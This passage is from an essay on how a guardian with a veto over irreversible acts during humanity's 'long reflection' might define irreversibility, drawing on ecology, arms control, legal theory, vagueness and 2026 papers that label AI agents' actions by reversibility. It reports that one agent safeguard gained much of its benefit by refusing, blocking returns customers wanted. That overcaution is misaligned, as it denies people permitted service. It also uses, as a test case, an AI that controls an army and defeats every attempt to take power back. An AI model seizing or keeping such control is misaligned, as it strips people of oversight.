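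One commenter in the forum thread replies that the long reflection can permit a great many changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as it firmly prohibits those that are irreversible even in principle. Another repeats the argument from resources, answering that with enough money and coordination it isn't clear that any choice except extinction is irreversible. Hanson concedes that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, so his objection applies to a guardian with a narrow mandate only if that mandate widens.

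Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), attacks the order of events:

1. The long reflection can begin only when existential risk is close to zero.
2. Getting there takes momentous and irreversible decisions. Ending the danger of nuclear war, for example, might take a global government or a single dominant power.
3. These are the kind of decisions that people want to think over during the reflection.
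4. Therefore humanity will have made some of them before the reflection starts.

MacAskill has imagined that people with enhanced intellects might do the reflecting, and Stocker replies that whether to alter human beings is one of the main questions to reflect on. The EA Forum entry on the long reflection makes a similar argument and concludes that reducing risk and keeping options open conflict throughout, so they can't be separate stages. A guardian appointed early might face this conflict in its first year. If it vetoed a world authority over nuclear weapons, it would leave in place a risk of the most irreversible loss.

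Stocker's second premise is open to doubt. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Ord guesses that the world could reach existential security with only enough binding international rules to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Governments can leave a treaty, so signing one need not be irreversible. But a treaty that anyone can leave may not hold for long. Stocker points out that whoever settles the galaxy first may gain more than by waiting, and that each party's fear of being second gives it a reason to break the agreement. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could stop parties from breaking it.

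His other complaint is about fairness. A reflection of 10,000 years would require some 500 generations to give up gains for the sake of people further from them in time than the builders of the pyramids are from us. Even if the reflection ended well, those generations would never get their share.

### Three ways to write the mandate

The simplest mandate ignores losses caused by a refusal. The definition of irreversibility alone then determines what the guardian can veto, and the guardian doesn't have to estimate how many people would die or how many galaxies would become unreachable if it refused. This limits its discretion but also forces it to make some terrible decisions. If changing an asteroid's orbit counts as irreversible, the guardian may block the mission even when the asteroid is heading for Earth.

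Under another mandate, losses from a refusal count equally with losses from the act. If that means the guardian may refuse only when refusing causes no irreversible loss, it can never refuse, because the argument from time shows that every refusal causes some. If it means that the guardian must choose the smaller loss, the guardian has to compare the loss of three galaxies with the chance that one is settled badly, or the deaths of patients this year with a risk to people in a thousand years. The mandate then sets no fixed limit on the veto. Judges with different ethics will weigh the losses differently, and the guardian's discretion becomes almost unlimited.

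The compromise is to withdraw the guardian's veto only when refusal would cause a loss above a certain size. This leaves most decisions as simple as under the first mandate, but it is difficult to decide how to measure size. In absolute terms, three galaxies are larger than anything on Earth, so the guardian would lose its veto over the probes at once. In relative terms, with a limit of 1 per cent of what is within reach, the guardian could hold them back for about 50 million years by Ord's figures. But if the same limit applied to people, the guardian could block the treatment for ageing until 80 million had died from lack of it, which would take 800 years at 100,000 deaths a year.

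The drafters could set separate limits for people and for galaxies, though that would mean deciding how much each matters. They would also need a rule for adding refusals together. If each refusal were judged separately against a limit of 10,000 deaths a year, a guardian could refuse ten medicines that would each save 2,000 people a year without reaching the limit.

### Permanent but trivial

The size of an irreversible loss also matters when the proposed act would cause it. Sunstein's examples of small irreversible changes are the loss of a wisdom tooth, the loss of a tiny forest with no wildlife, and a minute but permanent change in the earth's temperature. He argues that an irreversible change justifies strong precautions only if it is for the worse and reaches a certain magnitude. He compares this to the rule for preliminary injunctions, where the harm must be serious as well as irreparable.

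International agreements are often looser. The Rio Declaration of 1992 and the United Nations climate convention both refer to threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Read literally, "or" covers the wisdom tooth. A guardian's mandate should say "and", which gives it a second term that comes in degrees. Let *S* be the size of a permanent loss. The guardian may block an act *a* only if

*a* is irreversible, *S*(*a*) ≥ *s*, and *S*(refusing *a*) < *t*

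where *s* is the smallest loss worth a veto and *t* is the largest that a refusal may cause. Both are conventional thresholds. Sunstein's condition that the change be for the worse is missing because the guardian would need a theory of value to apply it, so the rule also covers large permanent improvements.

A definition that depends so heavily on the size of a loss still needs the word "irreversible". Without it, the guardian could block any policy with large effects, including a tax that the next parliament could repeal. The word is needed even if, as Sunstein suggests at one point, permanence matters only because it makes a harm larger.

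When the losses on both sides are large, the rule lets the act go ahead. Drafters who fear hasty acts more than slow ones could reverse that default. They could also tell the guardian to weigh the two losses, but that would bring back the unlimited discretion of the second mandate in the cases that matter most.

### Losses that follow from doing nothing

No wording of the mandate lets the guardian prevent a loss that happens because nobody acts. Suppose a government can build one of two asteroid defences or do nothing. The guardian can veto either defence or both, but it can't veto doing nothing, because that would be an order to build. If doing nothing leads to the impact, no veto can prevent it. The guardian also can't prevent the loss of galaxies that move out of reach because nobody applies to launch a probe.

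People can also evade the veto by replacing an act with an omission. A developer who is forbidden to drain the frog's last pond could buy the land and stop running the pump that keeps the pond full. The drafters could close this gap by treating the end of an established practice as an act. But a veto on switching off the pump would require the developer to keep it running for as long as the reflection lasts.

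## How the word has fared in ecology, disarmament and software

Nobody has tested whether different judges would apply any of these mandates the same way. But environmental scientists, nuclear negotiators, and engineers who build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating other software) have all had to sort real changes into reversible and irreversible ones.

### Environmental science

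The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III proposed a rule much like the guardian's mandate. His "reversibility maxim" forbids disturbing an ecosystem in such a way that "we cannot, if we later wish, put it back as it was". To follow it, people need to know which disturbances cannot be undone.

Buhr and colleagues reviewed how natural scientists use the word. They read 996 articles in full and found 91, published between 1997 and 2023, in which "irreversible" or "reversible" was key to the argument or findings. Only 23 of the 91 defined the term. Another 319 articles used the word in passing, 38 per cent of them in a warning.

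Scientists in one specialism may share a definition that they never write down, so the 74.7 per cent isn't a rate of disagreement. But judges on a guardian's panel would come from many specialisms and could not rely on an unwritten definition.

Buhr and colleagues find two senses of the word. In the relative sense, a change is irreversible within human time scales but perhaps not beyond them, like the loss of a glacier that might grow back in the next ice age. In the categorical sense, no reversal is possible. Their examples are extinction, total collapse and heavy water pollution, which leave the boundary of this second sense unclear. People with enough money have cleaned up badly polluted rivers, and Buhr and colleagues themselves note that companies now claim to undo extinctions.

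Articles that use the relative sense need to give a time scale. About 55 per cent of the 91 articles specified decades, centuries or millennia, and about 19 per cent gave a vague time scale or none. Climate scientists usually chose a period that matters to society, while ecologists often named none. Land managers think in years and decades, while researchers may think in centuries, so a manager can call a loss irreversible when an ecologist expects a full recovery.

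The definitions in the sample also differ on matters other than time. Suppose a lake turns murky when the fertiliser running into it rises above 10 units a year, and clears again only when the flow falls below 4. Under a definition that the climate scientist Tim Lenton gave in 2014, the change is irreversible, because cutting the flow back to 9 doesn't restore the clear water. Under a typology by Gordon and colleagues, the lake is hysteretic, and only lakes that never clear are irreversible. A 2022 study of carbon removal used a different baseline, counting a feature of the climate as reversible if it ended up within the normal variation of a world that had never exceeded the emissions target. By that standard, if warmer weather would have turned the lake murky anyway, the change is reversible even though the lake stays murky permanently.

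In the glossary of its fifth assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defined a change as irreversible if natural recovery took much longer than the change itself had taken. The sixth assessment's *Glossary* (2021) instead compares the time natural recovery takes with a "time scale of interest". Buhr and colleagues reproduce both definitions, which can give opposite results for the same change.

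| Change | Time to happen | Natural recovery | Fifth assessment | Sixth assessment, with a scale of 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forest burns down | 1 week | 60 years | Irreversible | Reversible |
| An ice sheet melts | 2,000 years | 2,000 years | Reversible | Irreversible |

The newer wording is better for a guardian because anyone who uses it must name a period. It doesn't specify whose interest sets that period or how much longer counts as "substantially longer". It also counts only natural recovery, which suits ice sheets but not a mandate. A tax that parliament could abolish next week would count as irreversible, because natural processes cannot undo it.

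Buhr and colleagues conclude that "irreversible" has become a thick concept in this research, one that both describes and evaluates a change. Studies of tipping points and similar shifts focused on irreversibility 75 times and on reversibility 25 times, while studies of attempts to repair damage focused more on reversibility. Two biologists who agree about a drained marsh might therefore choose different words because one studies the loss and the other the repair. The word also doesn't reliably favour caution. Some advocates of climate engineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) argue that it may be preferable to irreversible climate change.

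### Nuclear disarmament

Arms negotiators treat irreversibility as desirable. At their 2000 review conference, members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted 13 practical steps towards disarmament, including a principle of irreversibility. They reaffirmed those steps in 2010 and committed to applying the principle in their treaty negotiations, as New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* recounts. The United States has also demanded "complete, verifiable and irreversible" disarmament from North Korea.

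According to the critique, the same 13 steps called for full implementation of START II, a treaty cutting long-range warheads, and for strengthening the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, two years after governments had endorsed irreversibility, and Russia abandoned START II a day later.

A guardian that applied its mandate literally would have to let a government build a new warhead, because people can take it apart. But if a government found a way to disarm permanently, the guardian could veto it. The mandate's limit on the size of losses would prevent that veto only if giving up a weapon counted as a small loss, and the government giving it up might disagree.

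No known method of disarming is irreversible in the strict sense. Dismantling a warhead leaves its uranium or plutonium, which technicians can use to build another. A state can dilute its highly enriched uranium with natural uranium, but anyone with an enrichment plant can enrich it again. If the state demolishes the plant, its engineers still know how to build another. If they die without training successors, some of their practical skill is lost, but the physics remains in textbooks and everyone still knows that such a weapon can work. As with the weapon design among the test cases, the knowledge is the hardest part to remove.

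The obvious alternative to calling disarmament irreversible is to measure how long rearmament would take and what it would cost. Suppose a state could rebuild its arsenal in two months if it kept the parts, two years if it gave up the uranium, ten if it also demolished the plants and fifteen once the engineers had retired. Each stage makes rearmament harder, but none makes it impossible. A neighbour might be satisfied with ten years, and a more distant state with two. The figures would be lower for a country with a large civilian nuclear industry, even if it had dismantled the same things.

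Making disarmament harder to reverse can also make it harder to verify, as happened in South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990. According to *Embracing Irreversibility Amid NPT Diplomatic Deadlock*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the government destroyed its technical records before it invited international inspectors. Losing the records would have made it harder for a future government to rebuild the weapons, but it also made it harder for the inspectors to estimate how much uranium remained in the equipment, and so to verify that the government had declared everything.

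Researchers have worked on defining irreversibility in nuclear disarmament for more than a decade. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament Unmaking Nuclear Weapon Complexes*, traces the work from a study that the Swiss government commissioned in 2011 to projects that Britain and Norway funded in the early 2020s. An academic journal has since published three special issues with 20 articles, which *Exploring Applications of Irreversibility* introduces. This work hasn't produced an agreed measure of irreversibility, whether in cost and time or anything else. *Approaching Irreversibility in Global Nuclear Politics* (2023) proposes parameters for a definition, but also reports that governments have used the word in different, sometimes conflicting ways and considers whether the concept is superfluous. CSIS says the definition is still contentious.

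*The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) observes that negotiators want agreements to last, but also need enough flexibility in them to win support at home. Governments leave "irreversible" vague partly because this lets them endorse the principle without giving up that flexibility. Parties to a guardian's mandate would have the same motive for leaving the word undefined, and the guardian would then define it.

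### Labels for what AI agents do

An AI agent can delete a file, refund a customer or post a message, and its owners usually want it to ask a person before it does something that can't be undone. In 2026 several research groups tried to label such actions in advance. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 software tools into five classes in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from a small firm in Singapore. Sufi then went through 150 of the tools again.

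| Class | What it means | Tools | Second rating matched the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action changes nothing outside | 333 | 28 of 34 |
| Restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there | 31 | 1 of 31 |
| Compensable | A further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited, known cost | 18 | 5 of 16 |
| Hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 | 11 of 33 |
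| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | 115 | 30 of 34 |

An action is restorable only if it meets three conditions. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Suppose an agent changes the prices in an online shop. A log of the old prices meets the first condition. If only the manager can restore them, the action fails the second, and if a customer has already ordered at the new price, it fails the third.

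Sufi rated 148 of the 150 tools and set two aside for lack of evidence. His rating matched the first label in 75 cases, was higher in 67 and lower in 6. The two matched for 58 of the 68 tools at the ends of the scale, but for only 17 of the 80 in the three middle classes. A guardian needs only one dividing line, so the better test is whether each tool falls in the top class, irreversible, or below it. The two sets of labels agree on this for 109 of the 148 tools. Sufi moved 35 of the other 39 into the irreversible class.

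These numbers are weak evidence of how far independent judges would agree, and Waghmare and Sufi don't claim otherwise. An AI system proposed nearly all the ratings, and Sufi, one of the two authors, approved most of them in batches. A planned experiment with three reviewers didn't take place. The sample also includes every tool from the two smallest classes, where matches were rare, so a random sample would probably show more agreement.

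The reasons for the differences are more useful than the totals. Some differences came from mistakes, such as missing that a search tool could also write a file. Others came from different assumptions about whether outsiders would see the result, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for things going wrong. Suppose an agent renames a shared task, and the software emails everyone who follows it. Under the written rules, the action is reversible because the agent can change the name back. A reviewer who counts the email calls the same action irreversible. The two judgments rest on the same facts but differ on which effects belong to the action.

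Many tool makers attach simple hints to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes, and the result differed from their own labels for 118 of 481 tools. Their program applied its written rules as expected in all 738 checks. They had derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks can't show that the rules are right. But the results do suggest that the disagreement is about what the rules should say, and that applying them is easier.

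Waghmare and Sufi also tested some undo procedures by running them. In one test, another person added a paragraph to a file after the agent had edited it. Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original text but erased the new paragraph. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit, but it left the file unchanged when the agent and the other person had edited the same line. Reachability definitions overlook this problem because they count a change as reversible if people can get back to the earlier state, even if doing so destroys what others have since added. For example, fifty years after a highway opens, people may be able to remove it only by ruining the towns that have grown up along it.

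In another test, they found a flaw in one of their own labels. They had classed saving a new version of a program's code as restorable, but the standard way of undoing it lost information if the programmer was halfway through combining two versions. In a third test, the text in a closed browser tab came back in two of three browsers, so a single label for "closing a tab" would be wrong for some users.

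### Scores instead of classes

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the classes with a score between 0 and 1. For each tool, a person writes down what would undo it and assigns a weight *w* for confidence in the method. If the method leaves a loss, such as a cancellation fee, the person also assigns it a size, and the step scores

*w* × (1 − loss)

Any action that permanently uses up a resource or sends something to the outside world scores 0. A plan with several steps gets the score of its worst step, and the system blocks it if that score is below 0.80. With *w* = 0.9, the system allows an action with a loss of 0.10, which scores 0.81, and blocks one with a loss of 0.12, which scores 0.79.

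The 979 plans that the system approved had only four different scores.

| Score | Approved plans | Still approved at a threshold of 0.85 | Still approved at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 372 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.99 | 291 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.855 | 211 | Yes | No |
| 0.81 | 105 | No | No |

These gaps come from the few round numbers that people typed in, so they aren't natural breaks. Finer estimates of each loss would have filled them. The threshold also matters more in some settings than in others. In a separate run with airline bookings, 37 per cent of decisions had at least one option that passed at 0.80, and 18 per cent had one at 0.85. For shop orders, every decision had at least one passing option at both thresholds.

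Kang and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer service, with six AI models and three kinds of business. It raised the average task-completion score in 8 of the 18 combinations. Much of the benefit may have come simply from refusing. For airline bookings, a version that blocked nearly every change gained 0.087, about the same as the full system's 0.080. In the shop it blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted. The scores measure completed tasks, not harm prevented, so they can't show that the system blocked the right things.

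Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that people can compensate for, and irreversible ones. They wanted agents to cope when a user changes her mind halfway through a task. Their central claim is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". An agent that has done something irreversible that conflicts with the new instructions cannot fully satisfy them. Defenders of the long reflection make a similar argument about humanity.

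In 1,008 test runs, a user changed the instructions just after the agent had taken its first step that had no exact inverse. Zhai and colleagues' method undid the work from the first step that conflicted with the new instructions and kept everything before it. It scored about as well as undoing everything and starting again (3.07 against 3.17 out of 5), and discarded 0.78 steps per run instead of 11.41. But the tools were simulated, and the researchers had labelled each one in advance. The experiment therefore shows how well the method works when the labels are correct, but not whether other people would have chosen the same labels.

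They would not have done so for one of an agent's most common actions. The table applies the three papers' written criteria to the same four actions.

| Action | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a private file | Restorable | Close to 1 | Reversible |
| Booking a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee | Compensable | Reduced by the fee | Compensable |
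| Sending an email to a customer | Irreversible | 0 | Compensable |
| Deleting the only copy of some data | Irreversible | 0 | Irreversible |

Zhai and colleagues count the email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi look at what the customer now knows, which a correction can't erase. By Zhai and colleagues' standard, even the radio message among the test cases might be compensable, since people could send a second message asking the listeners to ignore the first.

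### Acts that nobody has tried to undo

Engineers can copy a system, perform an action, undo it and compare the result with the original, which is how Waghmare and Sufi found the fault in their own label. A guardian couldn't test the handover of a government to an AI this way, because there is no spare copy of the country. Climate scientists have a similar problem. According to a 2021 study that Buhr and colleagues quote, researchers without prior knowledge of a system generally can't tell whether it has passed a tipping point except by reversing the pressure on it and watching what happens.

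The eight test cases vary in how much past experience a judge could draw on. Cities have torn up highways, and courts have set aside clauses meant to be unamendable. Biologists have tried to bring back extinct species, with disputed results. But nobody has recalled a self-replicating probe, taken power back from an AI that controlled an army, or restored a motive that all of humanity had lost. For these acts, judges would have to estimate the probability of restoration in the five settings without any precedent, and honest judges could differ widely.

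Waghmare and Sufi class any tool their program doesn't recognise as irreversible. This is sensible for an agent, because the label only stops it from acting alone, and a person can still approve the action. A guardian has nobody above it to ask, so the same default would let it veto everything new, including the first trial of a vaccine. Treating unrecognised actions as reversible would instead allow the first space probes to launch.

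The three conditions for exact restoration carry over better, because judges can ask an applicant to show that an act meets them before it goes ahead. The handover to an AI fails the second, since the citizens could not take power back without the AI's consent. Publishing the weapon design fails the third as soon as a stranger reads it. Judges can reach both verdicts from the plan alone, without predicting how history will turn out.

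A change in people's motives can meet all three conditions. A laboratory could record the old motives and keep the means of restoring them, and if everyone in the world took part, no outsider would be left to see the result. The conditions therefore miss this case, as the reachability test did.

The conditions are also too strict for ordinary life. In the software registry, 115 of the 203 tools that change anything are classed as irreversible, many because they send something to another person. Telling a neighbour a secret fails the third condition just as publishing the weapon design does, so a guardian that relied on the conditions alone could forbid both.

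## Bright line or matter of degree

Each of the four definitions either fails to cover an act that defenders of the long reflection fear or lets the guardian veto acts in ordinary life, and some do both. The table compares the earlier verdicts. "Block" means that the guardian may veto the act when somebody proposes it. The option-value column assumes a judge who counts future populations. The reachability column is based on what a party that wants the act undone could do without everyone else's help.

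| Test case | Physical | Option value | Reachability | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstellar probes | Allow | Block | Block | Block |
| Radio message | Block | Disputed | Block | Allow |
| Handing control to an AI | Allow | Block | Block | Block |
| Weapon design | Allow | Block | Block | Block |
| Species dying out | Depends on the feature | Depends on the frog's worth | Depends on the feature | Depends on the feature |
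| Highway through a forest | Allow | Depends on the threshold | Uncertain | Probably block |
| Unamendable clause | Allow | Depends on later obedience | Depends on the party's powers | Depends on the enforcer |
| Altered motivation | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |

No act is blocked in all four columns. The probes, the AI handover and the weapon design are each blocked in three, and only the physical test allows them. The altered motives are blocked in one. The second table compares the definitions on the four demands and shows what kind of line each definition draws.

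| | Physical | Option value | Reachability | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers Ord's two examples | No | Yes, on most estimates | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves ordinary life alone | Mostly, though lamps and radio masts need an exemption | Yes, with a sensible threshold | Only if the description of states omits it | No |
| Judges agree | Yes | No | Yes, once they share a map | No, since verdicts are forecasts |
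| Neutral between values | Yes, except in choosing the feature | No | Yes, except in choosing the description | Yes, if persuasion counts the same as a drug |
| Kind of line | Natural break | Conventional threshold | Natural break if outcomes are certain, otherwise conventional | Conventional threshold |

The physical test has a natural break, but on launch day the probes are on the wrong side of it. Reachability has a natural break only when outcomes are certain. The other two definitions need a chosen numerical threshold from the start, unless self-enforcing machines one day create a gap between arrangements that last decades and arrangements that last forever.

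The words "much less" in *AGI and Lock-in* and "cherished" in Sunstein's second conception don't draw either kind of line, because they don't specify a point on any scale.

Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, discusses a rule from insurance that suggests another natural break. Insurers try to maximize their average profit but avoid any decision that could bankrupt them, because a firm can recover from a loss but not from bankruptcy. A guardian could likewise separate acts that leave people unable to correct anything from acts that destroy one thing. It would then veto the AI handover but allow the highway. It might not veto the probes, because the people who stay on Earth could still correct their other mistakes. Where the break falls also depends on whose ruin counts, since, as Persson points out, the owners of a bankrupt company can start a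 new one.

### One more unit of effort

When a scale has no natural break, an old paradox applies to any word that depends on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), revised in 2025, the puzzle probably began with the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC and takes its name from the Greek for "heap". One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and one more grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains aren't a heap either. The same argument works for undo cost:

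1. An act that takes 1 unit of effort to undo is reversible.
2. If an act that takes *n* units to undo is reversible, so is an act that takes *n* + 1.
3. Therefore an act that takes a trillion units to undo is reversible.

The reasoning also works in reverse. If an act that takes a trillion units is irreversible, and taking one unit less never makes a difference, then an act that takes one unit is irreversible too. The arguments from resources and from time led to the same two opposite conclusions, that no act is irreversible and that every act is.

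The second premise causes the problem. Philosophers call a word tolerant if a tiny change never affects whether it applies, and "irreversible" seems tolerant. In a version called the forced march, a questioner asks a competent speaker for a verdict on each case in the series, one at a time. A guardian that follows its own precedents would face such a series in practice. Suppose it allows a road that would cost 10 million to remove, and each later applicant asks for something 1 per cent costlier to undo than the last. No single step seems to justify a refusal, but after 463 more applications the guardian has allowed an act that would cost a billion to undo.

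The end of the long reflection has the same problem. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington describes a "mañana paradox", in which a task needs doing but it never matters whether someone does it today or tomorrow. One more year of reflection may always seem worthwhile, so the guardian could keep its veto for ever without anyone deciding that it should.

According to the epistemic theory of vagueness, a sharp boundary exists, but nobody can know where it lies. Even if the theory is true, it doesn't help a judge, whose verdict near the boundary could be right only by luck. In Delia Graff Fara's account, the boundary moves with the speaker's interests and is never at the point the speaker is considering. If so, the guardian and the applicant would have different boundaries because their interests conflict.

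Supervaluationists hold that a vague word definitely applies only if it applies on every acceptable way of making it precise. On this view, an act is definitely irreversible if it is irreversible under every reasonable choice of settings, definitely reversible if it is reversible under all of them, and otherwise undecided. This describes the situation well, but a guardian must either veto an act or allow it. The drafters could tell it to allow all undecided acts, though they would still have to say where the undecided acts begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness makes this point with twilight, which lies between day and night but has no clear beginning.

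### What a number settles

A numerical limit keeps the line from shifting through a series of similar cases. If the mandate sets the limit at 10 million, an act that costs 10.1 million to undo exceeds it, however much it resembles an act that costs 9.9 million. People will then argue about how to measure the cost and why the limit is 10 million.

The argument about measurement has calculable limits. Suppose two assessors each make an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within 20 per cent of an act's true cost. They will always agree on whether the act exceeds the 10 million limit if its true cost is below 8.3 million or above 12.5 million. At 9 million, each has a 22 per cent chance of putting the cost over the limit, so they disagree about 35 per cent of the time, and at 10 million they disagree half the time. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, as they might be for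 an AI handover, the assessors could disagree about any act that costs between 1 million and 100 million. A numerical limit therefore helps most with acts that people know how to measure.

The choice of number is harder to defend. Persson asks how difficult a process must be to reverse before it deserves special treatment. The line could go where reversal is too expensive for the decision-makers to risk, where existing technology can't do it, where no technology plausible within a reasonable future could do it, or where reversal is impossible by definition. He doesn't choose among these, but suggests relating "irreversible" to the value at stake and to what is practically possible. He is suspicious of any general principle that settles how severe a loss must be, because one person's value judgement would be hidden in a rule for everyone. He would leave the matter to the people concerned in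 each case. That advice suits a planning inquiry, but if a guardian followed it, people could dispute the guardian's power in every case, which the number was meant to prevent.

Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, tried several ways of making a well-known version of that principle more precise and concluded that each made it less plausible. The 10 million limit is also precise but implausible. It blocks a concrete pier that nobody minds if removing it would cost 11 million, but allows someone to drain a marsh that thousands of people love if restoring it would cost 9 million.

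They also describe a problem with setting the threshold of evidence. If a principle against harm applies on very little evidence, almost any activity triggers it, even a gardener's use of weed killer. If it requires a lot of evidence, it no longer covers the uncertain cases it was meant for. In the schema, the threshold is how sure the guardian must be that π is below *q*. A guardian that had to be 95 per cent sure could not block the first probe, because nobody has ever tried to catch one.

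### A horizon of ten years or a thousand

To show the effect of one number, this table keeps the other settings fixed. π is the chance that people will actually restore the feature, with no limit on cost, and the mandate requires at least an even chance (*q* = 0.5). A developer drains the frog's pond, so there is an act to veto, and the feature to restore is the frog's traits.

| Test case | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | Assumption |
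|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstellar probes | Block | Block | Block | Nobody catches all the copies |
| Radio message | Block | Block | Block | Nothing can overtake it |
| Handing control to an AI | Block | Block | Block | The AI defeats every attempt |
| Weapon design | Block | Block | Block | Some copy survives |
| Draining the frog's last pond | Block | Allow | Allow | Biologists will probably revive the traits in about 50 years |
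| Highway through a forest | Block | Block | Allow | The trees need four undisturbed centuries |
| Unamendable clause with a loyal court and army | Block | Block | Allow | A 0.2 per cent chance of reversal each year |
| Altered motivation | Block | Block | Block | A 0.01 per cent chance of reversal each year |

The guardian may veto all eight acts with a horizon of 10 years, seven with a horizon of 100 and five with a horizon of 1,000. The clause's chance of reversal is 2 per cent after 10 years, 18 per cent after 100 and 86 per cent after 1,000. The result for the highway changes because officials have time to try again. If they replant after every disturbance, the chance of getting four quiet centuries in a row within ten centuries is 0.83, up from the earlier 0.41.

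The long horizon limits the veto to the acts that defenders of the long reflection fear most, whereas a 10-year horizon would also cover a power station that takes 15 years to dismantle. But under a 1,000-year horizon, a bad clause would count as reversible if somebody would probably repeal it eventually, even if some forty generations had to live with it first. A greenhouse gas that clears in 300 years would also count as reversible.

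In this example, the verdict changes at a horizon of about 50 years for the frog, 350 for the clause and 600 for the highway. The next change comes at about 6,900 years, when the altered motives reach an even chance of reversal. Any horizon between about 600 and 6,900 years gives the same verdicts on all eight acts, which makes the gap a natural break. But the gap depends on assumed rates and on a list of only eight acts, and a longer list would probably fill it.

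### A checkable line or an accurate one

Lawyers have long debated whether to write precise rules, such as a speed limit of 100, or broad standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares their costs. Rules usually take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the judges who assess them afterwards. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 hours to write and 1 hour per case to apply, while a standard takes 100 hours to write and 10 hours per case. The rule takes less work overall if there are more than 100 cases. This favours rules for roads and buildings, since a guardian would see thousands of them, and a standard for proposals to hand a government to an AI, since it would see perhaps one in a century.

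Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A rule can be complicated, as long as its content is fixed before anyone acts. The guardian's mandate could therefore set different limits for forests, fish stocks and treaties without becoming a matter of judgement. Such a mandate would forbid fewer harmless acts and permit fewer harmful ones than a crude rule, though it would take more work to write.

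The contrast between rules and standards describes judges as well as laws. Sullivan (1992), in *The Supreme Court, 1991 Term*, applied it to the justices of the American Supreme Court. Judges who prefer standards can respond to facts that no drafter foresaw, but the people whose cases they hear find it harder to predict how they will rule.

An arbitrary rule can be better than case-by-case judgment even when it produces more mistakes. Suppose an expert panel deciding whether a wood is too old to replace is wrong in 1 case in 20, while a rule protecting any wood over 200 years old by ring count is wrong in 1 case in 10. But a second, equally accurate panel with independent errors would disagree with the first in nearly 1 case in 10. Under the rule, a landowner can count the rings before buying the land, and a guardian with a grudge can't pass off a refusal as an honest error, because anyone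 else can count them too.

The checkable line is better when the main danger is the guardian, as with thousands of small projects over several centuries, where the guardian could slowly extend its power. The accurate line is better when the main danger is the act itself, as with launching the probes, after which a guardian that followed a bad rule may get no chance to correct it.

Drafters can't remove all vagueness anyway. Endicott's *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (1997) argues that courts often can't decide a case just by giving effect to the law, because the law doesn't settle it, and that they can't always treat like cases alike. His later book, *Vagueness in Law*, adds that the law itself is vague, not just its language, so careful wording can't fully solve the problem. He doesn't conclude that the rule of law is impossible, since judges have a separate duty to resolve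 disputes that the law leaves open.

This defence works for courts because the judge is separate from the parties. A guardian that refuses an application is a party to the dispute, so if it also decided the unclear cases, it would be setting the limits of its own power. The mandate would need a separate court for those cases or a default rule, such as allowing any act on which the text is unclear.

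### What a 95 per cent test would block

Even a test that is usually right can produce mostly wrong refusals, because gravely irreversible acts are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 proposals are gravely irreversible, and that the guardian's test correctly classifies 95 per cent of both these and the other proposals. On average, the guardian blocks 9.5 of the 10 grave acts and 49.5 of the other 990 proposals, so about 50 of its 59 refusals are wrong. It also allows an average of one grave act per 2,000 proposals.

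Two ways of reducing the mistakes are to make the test better and to change how readily it leads to a refusal. The second only trades one kind of mistake for the other. If the scores of grave and harmless acts follow bell curves of equal width, moving the cut-off has these results for each batch of 1,000:

| Setting | Grave acts caught | Harmless acts blocked | Total blocked | Grave acts missed |
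|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 83% | 10 | 18 | 1.7 |
| As above | 95% | 50 | 59 | 0.5 |
| Strict | 99% | 166 | 176 | 0.1 |
| Very strict | 99.9% | 417 | 427 | 0.01 |

Each stricter setting adds more wrong refusals for every extra grave act it stops. Moving from the lenient setting to the 95 per cent one adds about 34 per act, the next step about 290, and the last about 2,800. Some of those refusals would block medicines, and others would delay changes that make people safer.

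Persson notes that nobody can avoid both false alarms and missed dangers. Never raising a false alarm would require making no claims about the world, and never missing a danger would require ruling out nothing except contradictions. Which error is worse depends on what is at stake. In his example, a county with high unemployment wants to stock a lake with a fish that anglers like, and researchers suspect that the fish might be invasive but can't prove it without releasing it. Persson leaves the decision to the people concerned, because it depends on how they value the lake and the jobs.

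Defenders of the long reflection would probably accept many wrong refusals to prevent one disaster. But strictness alone won't protect a long reflection. Suppose each year's batch contains ten grave acts, and missing any one of them ends the reflection. If the guardian's test catches 95 per cent of grave acts, the reflection has a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting ten years. At 99.9 per cent, the chance is 90 per cent for ten years but close to zero for a thousand. The guardian would have to be nearly perfect on the few acts that could end the reflection, which is only possible if those acts are easy to recognise.

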